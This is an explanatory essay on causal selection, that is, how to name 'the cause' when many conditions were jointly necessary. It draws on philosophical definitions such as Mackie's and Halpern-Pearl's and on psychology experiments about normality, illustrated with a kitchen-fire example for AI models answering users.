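# How AI assistants should pick out the cause when many conditions are jointly necessary

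## What does it mean to pick out "the cause" when several conditions were all needed?

Causal selection is singling out one or a few of the conditions an event depended on and calling them its cause. Most events depend on many conditions, so most everyday statements about causes involve causal selection, usually without the speaker noticing. An AI assistant (a chatbot or software agent built on a large language model) must do the same whenever a user asks why something happened and expects an answer of a sentence or two.

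Take a kitchen fire. A cook puts a pan of oil on high heat and goes to another room to take a phone call. The oil overheats and catches fire. A month earlier someone disconnected the smoke alarm because it kept going off during dinner, so nobody notices the fire until it has ruined the cupboards and the ceiling. Suppose also that the cook, if present, would have turned the heat down at the first wisp of smoke, and that a working alarm would have brought someone with a fire blanket while the flames were still confined to the pan. The flame then needed oxygen, a hot pan and an absent cook. The damage needed all of those and the disconnected alarm as well. (The alarm made no difference to whether the oil ignited.)

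"What caused the damage?" therefore has at least four true answers, and we could add more, such as that the oil was flammable, the cupboards were wooden, or the phone rang. Few of them are useful. The owner already knows there was oxygen in the room, but if they learn that the alarm was disconnected, they can reconnect it.

In an example from Henne (2021), one car runs a red light and hits another. The crash also required the second car to drive through its green light and the space between them to be clear, yet people are tempted to name only the car that ran the red light as the cause. Researchers call the difficulty of explaining this the causal selection problem. Bar-Asher Siegal, Bassel and Hagmayer, in *Causal selection*, describe it as the choice of "the cause" among conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the effect. They add that speakers also choose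 a grammatical construction to express the causal link. Someone who picks the alarm as the cause of fire damage can say "the alarm caused the damage" or "the fire spread because the alarm was off", and the second sounds much more natural.

### The but-for test

A necessary condition, which lawyers call a but-for cause, is one without which the event would not have happened in the circumstances. To test a condition, we imagine the situation with only that condition changed and everything else as close as possible to how it was. If the cook had been at the stove, the oil would never have got hot enough to ignite. If there had been nitrogen in place of air, nothing would have burned. If the burner had been off, the oil would have stayed cold. If the alarm had been connected, the oil would still have caught fire, but the cupboards would have survived. All four conditions pass the test, and so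 would the phone call. Courts also find that many conditions pass, so they add a second test to decide which of them a person is held responsible for.

Lewis (1973) built a philosophical theory on this idea in *Causation*. One event is a cause of another if the second would not have occurred without the first, and what would have occurred depends on the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Lewis lengthened the list of causes further by also counting an event when a chain of such dependences leads from it to the effect, even if the effect would have occurred without it.

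An absent cook was necessary for this fire "in the circumstances", but not for kitchen fires in general, since faulty wiring can start one while the cook is standing there. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates the two kinds of claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, the kind scientists mostly care about. The claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year is about a single event. Neither kind of claim settles the other. For example, unattended pans do cause fires, but this fire might still have started in the toaster. General claims are also ambiguous. As Lewis pointed out, "events of kind C cause events of kind E" can mean that some C-event has caused some E-event, that every E-event has a C-event among its causes, or that every C-event brings about an E-event. A user who asks what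 caused the damage wants an answer about a single event. Woodward writes in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that selection shows most clearly in answers of that kind, but leaves open how far general claims follow the same pattern.

The way the conditions combine matters as well. Halpern uses a forest fire with two possible contributors, a lightning strike and a match that an arsonist drops. In a conjunctive structure the outcome occurs only if all the contributing events occur: the forest burns only if there is both lightning and a match. Writing 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen", fire = min(lightning, match). In a disjunctive structure any one of the contributing events is enough, and fire = max(lightning, match). The kitchen is conjunctive throughout:

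flame = min(oxygen, hot pan, absent cook)

damage = min(flame, disconnected alarm)

Suppose a faulty toaster had also set fire to the cupboards at the same moment as the pan, and either fire alone would have ruined them. The two fires would then form a disjunctive structure. The but-for test gives the awkward result that neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have ruined the cupboards anyway.

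### Two stricter definitions, and why neither ranks the conditions

A more careful definition of causation does not shorten the list of causes, and two of the best-known definitions show why.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, begins with experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire in that house, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls the short-circuit an "INUS condition", from the initials: an insufficient but necessary part of a larger condition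 that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions A needed to produce P, and Y for all the other ways P could have come about. Saying that A caused P on a particular occasion then means, roughly, that A and X were present and none of the alternatives in Y was.

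Mackie's definition fits if A is the cook's absence. X then contains the oxygen, the hot pan and the disconnected alarm, along with negative conditions such as the lack of a sprinkler, and Y contains wiring faults, dropped candles and the like. The definition fits just as well if A is the disconnected alarm and the cook's absence moves into X. Oxygen would also appear in nearly every set in Y, but the definition expressly allows for a condition that every sufficient set shares. So all four conditions qualify, and the formula does not rank them.

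Mackie narrows the list of conditions with what he calls the causal field, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and then exposure to radiation can be the answer. If the question means "why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", radiation cannot be the answer, because every man in the comparison was exposed to it. Similarly, oxygen cannot be the cause if the field is this kitchen over the past year, because the kitchen had oxygen in it every day. But somebody has to choose the field before it can rule out any conditions, and Mackie concedes that it is in general "an arbitrary matter" whether a given feature counts as a possible cause or as part of the field.

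The Halpern-Pearl definition, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001, came from a different worry. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the throw fails the but-for test, yet everyone wants to call it the cause. Halpern's 2015 version handles the case with three clauses, which in plain words run as follows:

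1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if one holds those facts as they actually were and changes the candidate, the outcome does not happen.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.)

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw. No set of facts we could hold fixed would make the breaking depend on Billy's throw in this way, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever Billy does.

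In the kitchen example, changing any one of the four conditions prevents the damage, so each condition satisfies the second clause without freezing any facts. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three published versions of the definition. The 2015 version distinguishes conjunctive from disjunctive structures. In the disjunctive forest fire, the lightning and the match together count as the cause, and each alone is only part of it. But within a conjunctive structure, the 2015 version treats every condition alike. Where the definition alone gives results that people find odd, Halpern adds a separate measure of how normal the imagined alternatives are, which does not come from the causal equations.

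### Is the choice arbitrary?

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that because the conditions have equal standing, the real cause is the whole set of them, and nobody has a philosophical right to call only one of them the cause. People do so anyway, and Mill regarded the way they choose as capricious. When a stone thrown into water sinks, one may say that the cause was the earth, the stone's being within range of the earth's attraction, or its being heavier than the water it displaced, and in conversation people treat any of these answers as complete. Mill noticed that people tend to pick the event that came last, such as a slip on a ladder, but he found too many exceptions to make this a rule. For example, a sentry's absence can be called the cause of a surprise attack, although an absence produces nothing. The cook and the alarm are cases of the same kind.

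Lewis took a similar position. He observed that people may select "the abnormal or extraordinary causes", the ones under human control, the ones they think good or bad, or simply the ones they want to talk about. He had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" and turned to what he considered the prior question, what it is to be one of the causes at all. In a later essay on causal explanation, he described how an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner together cause a car crash.

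Woodward reads the 1973 passage as a claim that selection is too unsystematic, or too irrelevant to philosophy, to be worth a theory. Lewis may not have committed himself to that much. He declines to discuss selection in the passage, and in a footnote he recommends another philosopher's treatment as one that would meet his needs. Still, the passage was influential for a long time, and the broader attitude goes back to Mill. According to Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, most writers since Mill have thought that only a pragmatic answer was possible, one that refers to the purposes of the people talking. Franklin-Hall disagrees and looks for a principled answer in a trade-off between abstraction (roughly, how much detail an explanation leaves out) and stability (roughly, how well it holds up when circumstances vary).

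In the 1980s, Germund Hesslow gave the reply that bears most directly on question-answering. As Hilton (1991) describes it in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, a why-question always compares the case in which the event happened with a contrast case in which it did not, even if the comparison is unstated. A factor that differs between the two cases becomes "the" explanation, and the factors they share are treated as background. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan. If the question is why the United States did this instead of fighting on by conventional means, the usual justification is the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 and not North Korea in 1951, the answer may be that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. A state of war with Japan was also necessary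 for the decision, but it doesn't answer the first question, because the United States would have been at war either way.

The cause of the kitchen fire also depends on what the fire is compared with. The evening before, the cook used the same pan in the same room under the same dead alarm but stayed with it, so compared with that evening, the cause is the cook's absence. Compared with a neighbour's pan fire that only scorched the stovetop because the alarm worked, the cause is the dead alarm. Oxygen would be the cause only if the comparison were with something like a chamber full of nitrogen, which no householder has in mind.

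This only partly refutes Mill. He could answer that the caprice now lies in choosing the contrast rather than the cause, and that this choice still depends on the speaker's purposes, as he said all along. A contrast can also leave several differences. If the cook was using a new oil that smokes at a lower temperature, the comparison with the previous evening no longer gives a single answer. But Hesslow's proposal does add a point missing from Mill's account, which is that some answers are wrong once the contrast is fixed. If the neighbour was also out of the room, the cook's absence is a false explanation of why this fire spread when the neighbour's did not.

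The regularity of people's selections supports the same conclusion. Woodward reviews experiments in which people's selections follow stable patterns, and argues that many of these patterns serve a purpose, for instance by conveying which condition would be the best one to change. Woodward also acknowledges that people sometimes select conditions they should not, given the goals that selection plausibly serves. How people choose is therefore evidence about how an assistant should choose, but it doesn't settle the question.

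The practical difficulty is that "what caused it?" seldom comes with its contrast attached, and whoever answers has to supply one. Most proposals for doing so fall under four norms:

- Abnormality: name the condition that departs from what usually happens (a statistical norm) or from what is supposed to happen under a rule, a duty, a moral standard or a design (a prescriptive norm), as people tend to do in conjunctive structures.
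- Normality: name the condition that was usual or proper, a preference that the experiments find in disjunctive structures.
- Intervention-relevance: name the condition whose change would be a feasible and reliable way to change outcomes of that kind.
- Listener interest: name the condition that the person asking does not yet know about and wants to know, given the alternative they have in mind.

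### Pedantic and loose answers

One of the two ways an answer can go wrong is pedantic attribution, which means calling every necessary condition a cause, or refusing to single one out, when the question asks for a selection. Suppose the owner of the kitchen asks an assistant what caused the damage. The assistant replies that there was no single cause, because the damage required oxygen, fuel, a source of heat, the absence of anyone who might have stepped in and the absence of a working alarm, and each of these was equally a cause. Every part of this answer is defensible under both Mackie's and Halpern's definitions, but it doesn't make the selection the owner asked for. It may not match ordinary usage either. Woodward cites experiments by Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick in which people did not judge a factor to be a cause when it was always present, as oxygen is almost everywhere on earth.

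A causal attribution is loose if it names one cause but omits other conditions the listener needs to know, or if it names something that nobody has shown to have mattered. "The cook left the pan unattended" is true, but it doesn't tell the owner why a pan fire destroyed the ceiling, and it omits the dead alarm, which is still in the home. "Probably an electrical fault" is loose in the second way, because it is a plausible explanation for a kitchen fire but no evidence supports it in this case.

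A better reply to the owner would be that the oil overheated while nobody was watching it, and that the fire spread because the smoke alarm was disconnected. That reply mentions three of the four conditions without being pedantic, because pedantry depends more on what the person asked for than on how many conditions the answer includes. A fire investigator who asks for every contributing condition should get the full list, including oxygen.

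## When do people name the abnormal condition, and when the normal one?

Most adults name the abnormal condition as the cause when the outcome needed every condition, but tend to name the normal one when any single condition would have been enough. Researchers have found this pattern in stories about people who break rules, in games of chance and in animations of colliding balls, and they now look for it in language models. The pattern is only a tendency, and in a 2025 study where adults had to choose between two conditions, 67% to 86% of them followed it. Young children in the study mostly named the normal condition in both kinds of case.

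### Pens, coins and a motion detector

The best-known story comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008). The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both do take them, despite the receptionist's reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. She has a problem only if both people take a pen, but participants tended to say that the professor caused it and agreed much less that the assistant did.

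*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews several follow-ups that separate what people usually do from what they are allowed to do. In one version, professors were also allowed to take pens. The professor's act was as common as before, but participants were significantly less inclined to call it the cause. In another version, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. The assistant's act was therefore the unusual one, but participants on the whole still chose the professor, who had broken a rule, as the cause.

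The smoke alarm in the kitchen fire resembles that last version. After a month, a dead alarm is normal for that kitchen in the sense of being usual, but alarms are still supposed to work. If people judge the dead alarm as they judged the professor, they will count it as abnormal.

Prescriptive norms affect what people call the cause, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the cause. Icard and colleagues cite a study of abortion and euthanasia in which participants with opposing moral views made correspondingly opposed judgements about what the people in the stories had caused. Statistical norms have their own effect. Oxygen is usually a poor answer to "what caused the fire?", but it would be a natural one if people struck matches all day and a fire started only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present.

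The abnormality of one condition also changes how people rate the others. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) showed this in four experiments in *Causal superseding*. In one story, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, and wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. The coin comes up heads and the dice total 12. Some participants were told that the total had to be greater than 2 (a 35 in 36 chance), and others that it had to be greater than 11 (a 1 in 36 chance). Participants gave the coin less credit for the win when the required dice total was unlikely.

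In a second story, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room at once, and Suzy and Billy set it off by walking in together. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there, although her behaviour was the same. In both stories, the effect disappeared in disjunctive versions, where Alex could win with either the coin or the dice and one person was enough to trigger the detector.

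*Causal superseding* argues against explaining this as people dividing up a fixed amount of causation, where a bigger share for Billy leaves less for Suzy. It cites studies in which several causes were each necessary for an outcome and people judged every one of them fully responsible. Someone can therefore name the dead alarm as a cause of the fire damage without thinking the cook contributed little.

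### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues propose a formula that yields all of these results. It starts from the idea that people judge whether C caused E by imagining how things might have gone. In some of the imagined cases C does not happen. The person then keeps everything else as it actually was and checks whether E would have failed to happen. This is a test of necessity. In the other imagined cases C does happen, and the person lets the remaining conditions vary and checks whether E still follows. This is a test of sufficiency. The strength of C as a cause is the proportion of imagined cases that pass their test:

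strength of C = P(not C) × necessity of C + P(C) × sufficiency of C

P(C) is the probability that a person imagines C happening. Icard and colleagues assume that normal events come to mind more readily, so P(C) is high when C is common or proper. They leave open how people combine the two kinds of normality into one number.

Now suppose that there are two possible causes, C and A, and both in fact happened. In a conjunctive structure, E would not have happened without C, so the necessity of C is 1. C produces E only when A is there as well, so its sufficiency is P(A). In a disjunctive structure, A would have produced E anyway, so the necessity of C is 0, and C guarantees E by itself, so its sufficiency is 1. Putting these values into the formula gives:

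conjunctive: strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

disjunctive: strength of C = P(C)

An example from Ozdemir and Walker (2025), in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, illustrates the formula. Cooper enjoys his coffee only if it has both sugar and cream. Diane enjoys hers with either. The office kitchen nearly always has sugar and rarely has cream. Suppose the probability of sugar is 0.9 and that of cream is 0.1, and that one morning the kitchen has both, so both colleagues enjoy their coffee.

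For Cooper, whose happiness is conjunctive:

cream = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

sugar = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

For Diane, whose happiness is disjunctive:

cream = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

sugar = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

So cream is the better explanation of Cooper's good mood, and sugar of Diane's. The answer reverses because people mostly imagine a rare event not happening, which gives necessity more weight, and a common event happening, which gives sufficiency more weight. In a conjunctive structure, each cause fully passes the necessity test, so the rare one is the better explanation. The common one is better in a disjunctive structure, where each cause fails the necessity test but passes the sufficiency test.

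The formula also fits Alex's game. The coin flip has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, so in the conjunctive version its strength is 0.99 when the dice roll is nearly certain to succeed and 0.51 when it is nearly certain to fail. In the disjunctive version its strength is 0.5 either way.

Older measures of causal strength do less well here, though their inventors mostly designed them for general causal claims. One subtracts the probability of the effect without C from its probability with C. In a conjunctive structure this difference equals P(A), so it correctly falls when the dice roll becomes unlikely. But it does not depend on the probability of C, so it cannot explain why people prefer an abnormal C. Icard and colleagues found no existing measure that accounted for more than two of the three effects they set out to explain: the preference for abnormal conditions, the influence of one condition's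 abnormality on the other's rating, and the absence of that influence in disjunctive structures.

### Testing the reversal

Because the formula was built to fit three known effects, a better test was its fourth prediction, which nobody had considered before, as far as Icard and colleagues knew. In a disjunctive structure, an abnormal event should seem *less* of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues called this abnormal deflation, and the familiar conjunctive effect abnormal inflation.

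Their first experiment used prescriptive norms. They recruited 480 people online and kept the 426 who answered two comprehension questions correctly. Each person read one of four stories in which Suzy always behaved properly and Billy either did or did not. The stories concerned the motion detector, a bridge collapse, deleted computer files and a car that needed a battery. Participants then rated their agreement that Billy caused the outcome on a scale from 1 to 7. The second experiment, with 370 people after exclusions, used statistical norms and four new stories. The mean ratings were:

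| Kind of norm | Structure | Abnormal event | Normal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences are statistically significant and go in the predicted direction. But the disjunctive ones are less than a point on a seven-point scale, while the formula would allow a difference as large as that between 0.1 and 0.9. The normal event in the disjunctive stories also scored only a little above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people were less reluctant to call it the cause than they were with the abnormal event, but not eager to. The statistical stories may also have been hard to follow, since 110 of the 480 people recruited for that experiment failed a comprehension question.

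An assistant that always names the abnormal event as the cause may disagree with people when either of two events would have been enough. Suppose a common kind of pan fire and a very rare toaster fault happen at the same time, and either alone would have ruined the cupboards. The assistant would name the toaster, but experiments suggest that people would lean slightly towards the pan.

The formula also predicts that in conjunctive structures, the abnormality of one condition should matter more when the other condition is abnormal too. If A has a probability of 0.9, lowering the probability of C from 0.9 to 0.1 raises C's strength only from 0.91 to 0.99. If A has a probability of 0.1, the same change raises it from 0.19 to 0.91. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports robust evidence of this interaction from a study of moral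 norms with 1,000 participants and one of norms of proper functioning (how a device is supposed to work) with 3,000. Few other findings in this field rest on as much data.

People also rank necessary conditions when a story mentions no rule or probability. In one example, Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter stops Jack. The spill required both Mike's and Peter's actions, but most people think Mike was more of a cause. Philosophers call Peter's contribution double prevention because he prevented Jack from preventing the spill. The title *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* indicates that normality also affects these judgements, but the ranking itself seems to have another source.

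### Physical events, and outcomes that have not happened yet

Most of the early experiments used written stories about people who misbehaved, so participants might have been judging who was at fault. Some psychologists do explain the preference for norm violations as a form of blame. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, therefore replaced the stories with animations of physical interactions. They found the same patterns of selection as in the stories, including cases in which people preferred the normal event.

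Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, also changed the timing by asking about outcomes that had not yet occurred. In their videos, two balls collide and one heads towards a goal through a forked tube, which a nearby paddle can block. Before each video, the instructions stated a rule, such as "the balls are not supposed to collide" or "the paddle is not supposed to block the tube". The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and viewers completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube or some other event.

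In the first experiment, with 275 viewers, people chose a factor more often when it broke the rule. This held for all three videos, but the rule changed the odds of the choice about 14-fold in one and less than 3-fold in another. In the video with the weakest effect, viewers chose the paddle's movement more often than the collision even when the collision broke the rule, so something other than abnormality had more influence on their choice.

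Henne and colleagues suspected that timing was the reason, because the paddle moved last in that video. In a later experiment with 365 viewers, they varied whether the paddle or the balls moved first. Viewers favoured the factor that broke a rule and, separately, the more recent one, which supports Mill's remark that people tend to pick the event that came last. Timing may not be the whole explanation, though. The paddle's movement in these videos ensured that the ball would reach the goal, but if the paddle stayed still, the ball could leave the tube by either of two exits, only one of which faced the goal. So moving was also closer than staying still to being sufficient for the ball to reach the goal.

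In the last experiment, 211 viewers learned a statistical norm by watching videos. Some saw five in which the balls never collided, and others saw five in which the paddle always blocked the tube. In the final video, the balls collided and the paddle did not move. Viewers again tended to choose as the cause whichever of the two was new to them. Putting smiling faces on the balls and describing them as controlled by people made the collision seem more intentional, but it had no statistically significant effect on which cause viewers chose.

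These results suggest that people pick out the cause of a future outcome in much the same way as the cause of a past one. For example, a user may ask an assistant what will cause a project to miss its deadline when the deadline is a week away and all the contributing conditions are already in place.

### A rival measure, based on correlation

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, keep the idea that people imagine alternatives but drop the separate tests of necessity and sufficiency. They propose that people call C the cause of E to the extent that C and E go together across the imagined cases. In simple causal structures where C and E have no common cause, this measure equals their correlation coefficient.

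They also assume that imagined cases stay fairly close to what really happened. For each condition, with probability *s*, a person copies the actual value. Otherwise the person draws a value according to how probable it is in general. If C actually happened, then:

probability of imagining C = *s* + (1 − *s*) × P(C)

The value of *s* that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. With that value, people imagine cream in the office kitchen with a probability of 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757, and sugar with a probability of 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.973. If *c* and *a* are these adjusted probabilities for two independent causes C and A, the correlation between C and the effect works out as follows:

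conjunctive: √[*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)]

disjunctive: √[*c*(1 − *a*) / (1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*))]

For the coffee drinkers, the two measures then compare like this:

| Measure | Cooper: cream | Cooper: sugar | Diane: cream | Diane: sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icard and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Quillien and Lucas | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Both measures favour cream for Cooper and sugar for Diane, so the standard two-cause experiments do little to decide between them. They differ, for example, in how the other cause affects ratings in a disjunctive structure. When Alex can win with either the coin or the dice, the first measure gives the coin a strength of 0.5 however likely a winning dice roll is. On the second measure, the coin's strength falls from 0.49 when a winning roll is very unlikely to 0.08 when it is nearly certain, because the coin then rarely decides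 the game. The evidence is mixed. Kominsky and colleagues found that the probability of a winning roll made no difference to ratings of the coin in the disjunctive version. But Quillien and Lucas point to a 2019 study by Morris and others, which varied the probabilities more finely and found that people rated a cause in a disjunctive structure higher when the alternative was unlikely.

Quillien and Lucas designed games with more than two causes to separate the measures more clearly. In these games, a player draws one ball from each of several urns and wins if enough of the balls are coloured. Participants first played ten rounds. They then watched another player win and rated, from 1 to 9, to what extent that player won because of each draw.

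In the first game, the player needs three coloured balls from four urns. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws a coloured ball from every urn. Since three would have been enough, no single draw was necessary. Necessity therefore adds nothing to the 2017 measure, and on that measure the likely draws should seem more causal. The correlation measure gives the unlikely draws a higher score, because winning depends mostly on them. Participants rated the unlikely draws as more causal, at 6.45 against 5.35. Only 37 people took part, but the difference was statistically significant. People may therefore prefer an abnormal event as the cause even when the outcome did not need it.

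The second game has three urns, with coloured balls making up 5%, 50% and 95% of their contents, and the player needs two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three, participants gave the highest rating to the middle urn, as the correlation measure predicts:

| Urn (share of coloured balls) | Mean rating when all three draws succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.52 |
| 50% | 6.52 |
| 95% | 5.12 |

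In many of the imagined rounds, the player misses with the 5% urn and succeeds with the 95% urn, so the middle urn decides the result. Participants ranked the 95% urn last, although the 2017 measure ranked it first. Always naming the most abnormal event would also have failed here, as would always naming the most normal one.

A separate group saw the player miss with the 95% urn and win with the other two. Both successful draws were now necessary, and participants rated the 5% urn above the 50% urn (7.65 vs. 6.36). Only the draws had changed, not the rules or probabilities, which is good evidence that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and do not just consider the general odds.

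A third game required one orange ball and one purple ball, with one urn for orange and two for purple. Both measures ranked the draws correctly within each round, but across rounds the measure from 2017 matched the average ratings more closely than the correlation measure did, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. The two were almost tied when Quillien and Lucas compared them on individual ratings instead of averages. In a fourth study, a pinball game with 357 participants, the correlation measure did better again, at 0.91 against 0.81. Some of the effects in that study were very small. For instance, the usual direction of a flipper that never touched the ball shifted the ratings by only about a fifth of a point on a nine-point scale.

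*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with a more realistic situation, in which causes produced their effects only with some probability and some causes were closer to the outcome than others. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as the leading models and also specified the mental steps by which people might reach their judgements. None of the models accounted for everything that participants did. An assistant therefore cannot rely on one of these formulas to identify the cause that people would choose, especially in an incident with a dozen contributing conditions with unknown probabilities.

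### When the normal condition wins

In the third urn game, which had an only partly disjunctive structure, participants clearly favoured a normal event that the outcome required over an unusual one that it didn't. The outcome required a coloured ball from the orange urn and from at least one of two purple urns. Coloured balls made up 95% of the orange urn, 90% of one purple urn and 5% of the other. When the player drew a coloured ball from all three, participants rated the orange draw highest, at 7.44, although it was the most predictable. They rated the likelier purple draw 6.17 and the unlikely one 4.11.

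Young children often choose the normal condition even when both conditions are necessary. Ozdemir and Walker tested 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults in three experiments whose scenarios included no people or moral rules. The first used toy stars that were supposed to spin. Participants watched each star four times. One star always spun, a cracked one spun half the time, and a badly cracked one never did. The experimenters then put pairs of stars on music boxes. A big box played music only if both stars spun, and a small box played if at least one did.

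In the test, participants either saw two stars spin and heard music or saw two stars fail to spin and heard nothing, and then chose which star explained the result. The big box played music only if both stars spun, so its music was conjunctive. Its silence when both stars failed was disjunctive, because either failure alone was enough to cause it. This let the researchers check that adults were responding to the structure and not to the size of the box or to the music.

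The second experiment replaced the test pairs with stars that spun three times in four and once in four, in case the children simply preferred a star that behaved the same way every time. The third replaced the boxes with fans that pushed balls towards a goal, so that everyone could see how the causes worked. The results were:

| Experiment | Adults: abnormal cause, conjunctive | Adults: normal cause, disjunctive | Children |
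|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, one fully predictable | 78% | 79% | 31 of 32 chose the normal cause |
| Stars, neither predictable | 67% | 86% | 30 of 32 chose the normal cause |
| Fans and balls | 71% | 79% | 43% chose the abnormal cause in conjunctive cases, 94% the normal cause in disjunctive ones |

The adult results are a recent replication of both halves of the pattern, except that in the second experiment, the 67% who chose the abnormal cause when both causes were needed was not significantly above chance (p = 0.061). Adults in that experiment still chose differently in the two structures.

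Among the children, the structure made no difference in the first two experiments but a significant one in the third. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helped the children imagine what would have happened if one fan had failed. But 43% is no different from guessing. The children had lost their strong preference for the normal cause in conjunctive cases without gaining one for the abnormal cause. That experiment also included only 32 children. In an earlier study by Samland and others, in which a hedgehog broke a rule against taking pens and a bear did not, five-year-olds had chosen the abnormal cause. The broken rule may have made that choice easier.

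More than half of the children first answered "both" and picked one cause only when the experimenter pressed them. In the conjunctive trials, "both" was correct, but it was also a simple case of pedantic attribution, since the question offered a choice between two causes.

The children may have matched causes to effects, linking the star that usually worked to the music and the star that usually failed to the silence. Some researchers have proposed a similar rule for adults, the correspondence hypothesis, under which people look for normal causes of normal effects and exceptional causes of exceptional ones. This rule can explain much of the adult pattern without assuming that people imagine alternatives. If the probability of cream is 0.1 and that of sugar is 0.9, Cooper is happy on 9% of mornings and Diane on 91%. Because Cooper's happiness is rare and Diane's is common, the rule predicts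 that people will name cream as the cause for Cooper and sugar for Diane. The two formal measures give the same result.

In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado tested the matching hypothesis directly against the measure of Icard and colleagues, in an experiment that also controlled for what the agents in the story knew. They called their test preliminary. Other results suggest that matching doesn't fully explain adults' judgments. The car battery story had a good outcome, so if people matched good outcomes to good behaviour, Billy's wrongdoing should have made him seem less of a cause. It made him seem more of one, though the effect was smaller than in the other conjunctive stories.

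The second urn game is harder to explain with the hypothesis. The chance of winning that game is one half, so by matching, participants should favour the 50% urn, and they did when all three draws succeeded. When the player missed with the 95% urn, the urns and the chance of winning were unchanged, but participants preferred the 5% urn. Adults appear to have asked which draw the win depended on in that round, which can't be determined by comparing how usual the causes and effects are.

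## Is the preference for norm violations part of causal thinking or a form of blame?

People don't blame an urn or a toy star, so blame cannot explain every case in which they pick the abnormal condition as the cause. But it might explain why they pick the person who broke a rule. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, give the example of Mark, who is rollerblading along a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside into Mark's path, and they collide. When asked for the cause of the accident, people overwhelmingly point to the cat. If the story adds that Mark was breaking a ban on rollerblading there, they overwhelmingly point to Mark, although the collision is the same.

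An assistant could copy this shift or correct for it. If people exaggerate Mark's causal role because they want to blame him, an assistant that copies them passes the bias on to everyone who asks. But if the shift is part of what people ordinarily mean by "cause", an assistant that ignores it will mislead people, who may take "the cat caused it" to mean that Mark did nothing wrong.

### Four explanations

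The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that the wish to blame inflates causal ratings. Alicke, Rose and Bloom set out a model in *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control* (2011) in which people react to a person's character, motives and actions before weighing the evidence, and a bad impression makes them want to blame that person. Because they also like to think of themselves as fair, they look for support for the blame, sometimes by exaggerating how much the person caused. But even very prejudiced observers are unlikely to blame someone who had no causal connection to the harm.

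Alicke's best-known experiment, from 1992, concerns a speeding driver who hits another car. In one version he is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine. Participants rated the driver as more of a cause of the crash when he was going home to hide the cocaine.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe hold that norms determine which alternatives people consider. *Cause and Norm* (2009) gives the example of a student who failed a test. She would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is worth her attention. Similarly, when someone breaks a rule, people imagine that person obeying it and notice that the outcome would not have happened. This account, of which Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength is one version, does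 not involve blame for the outcome.

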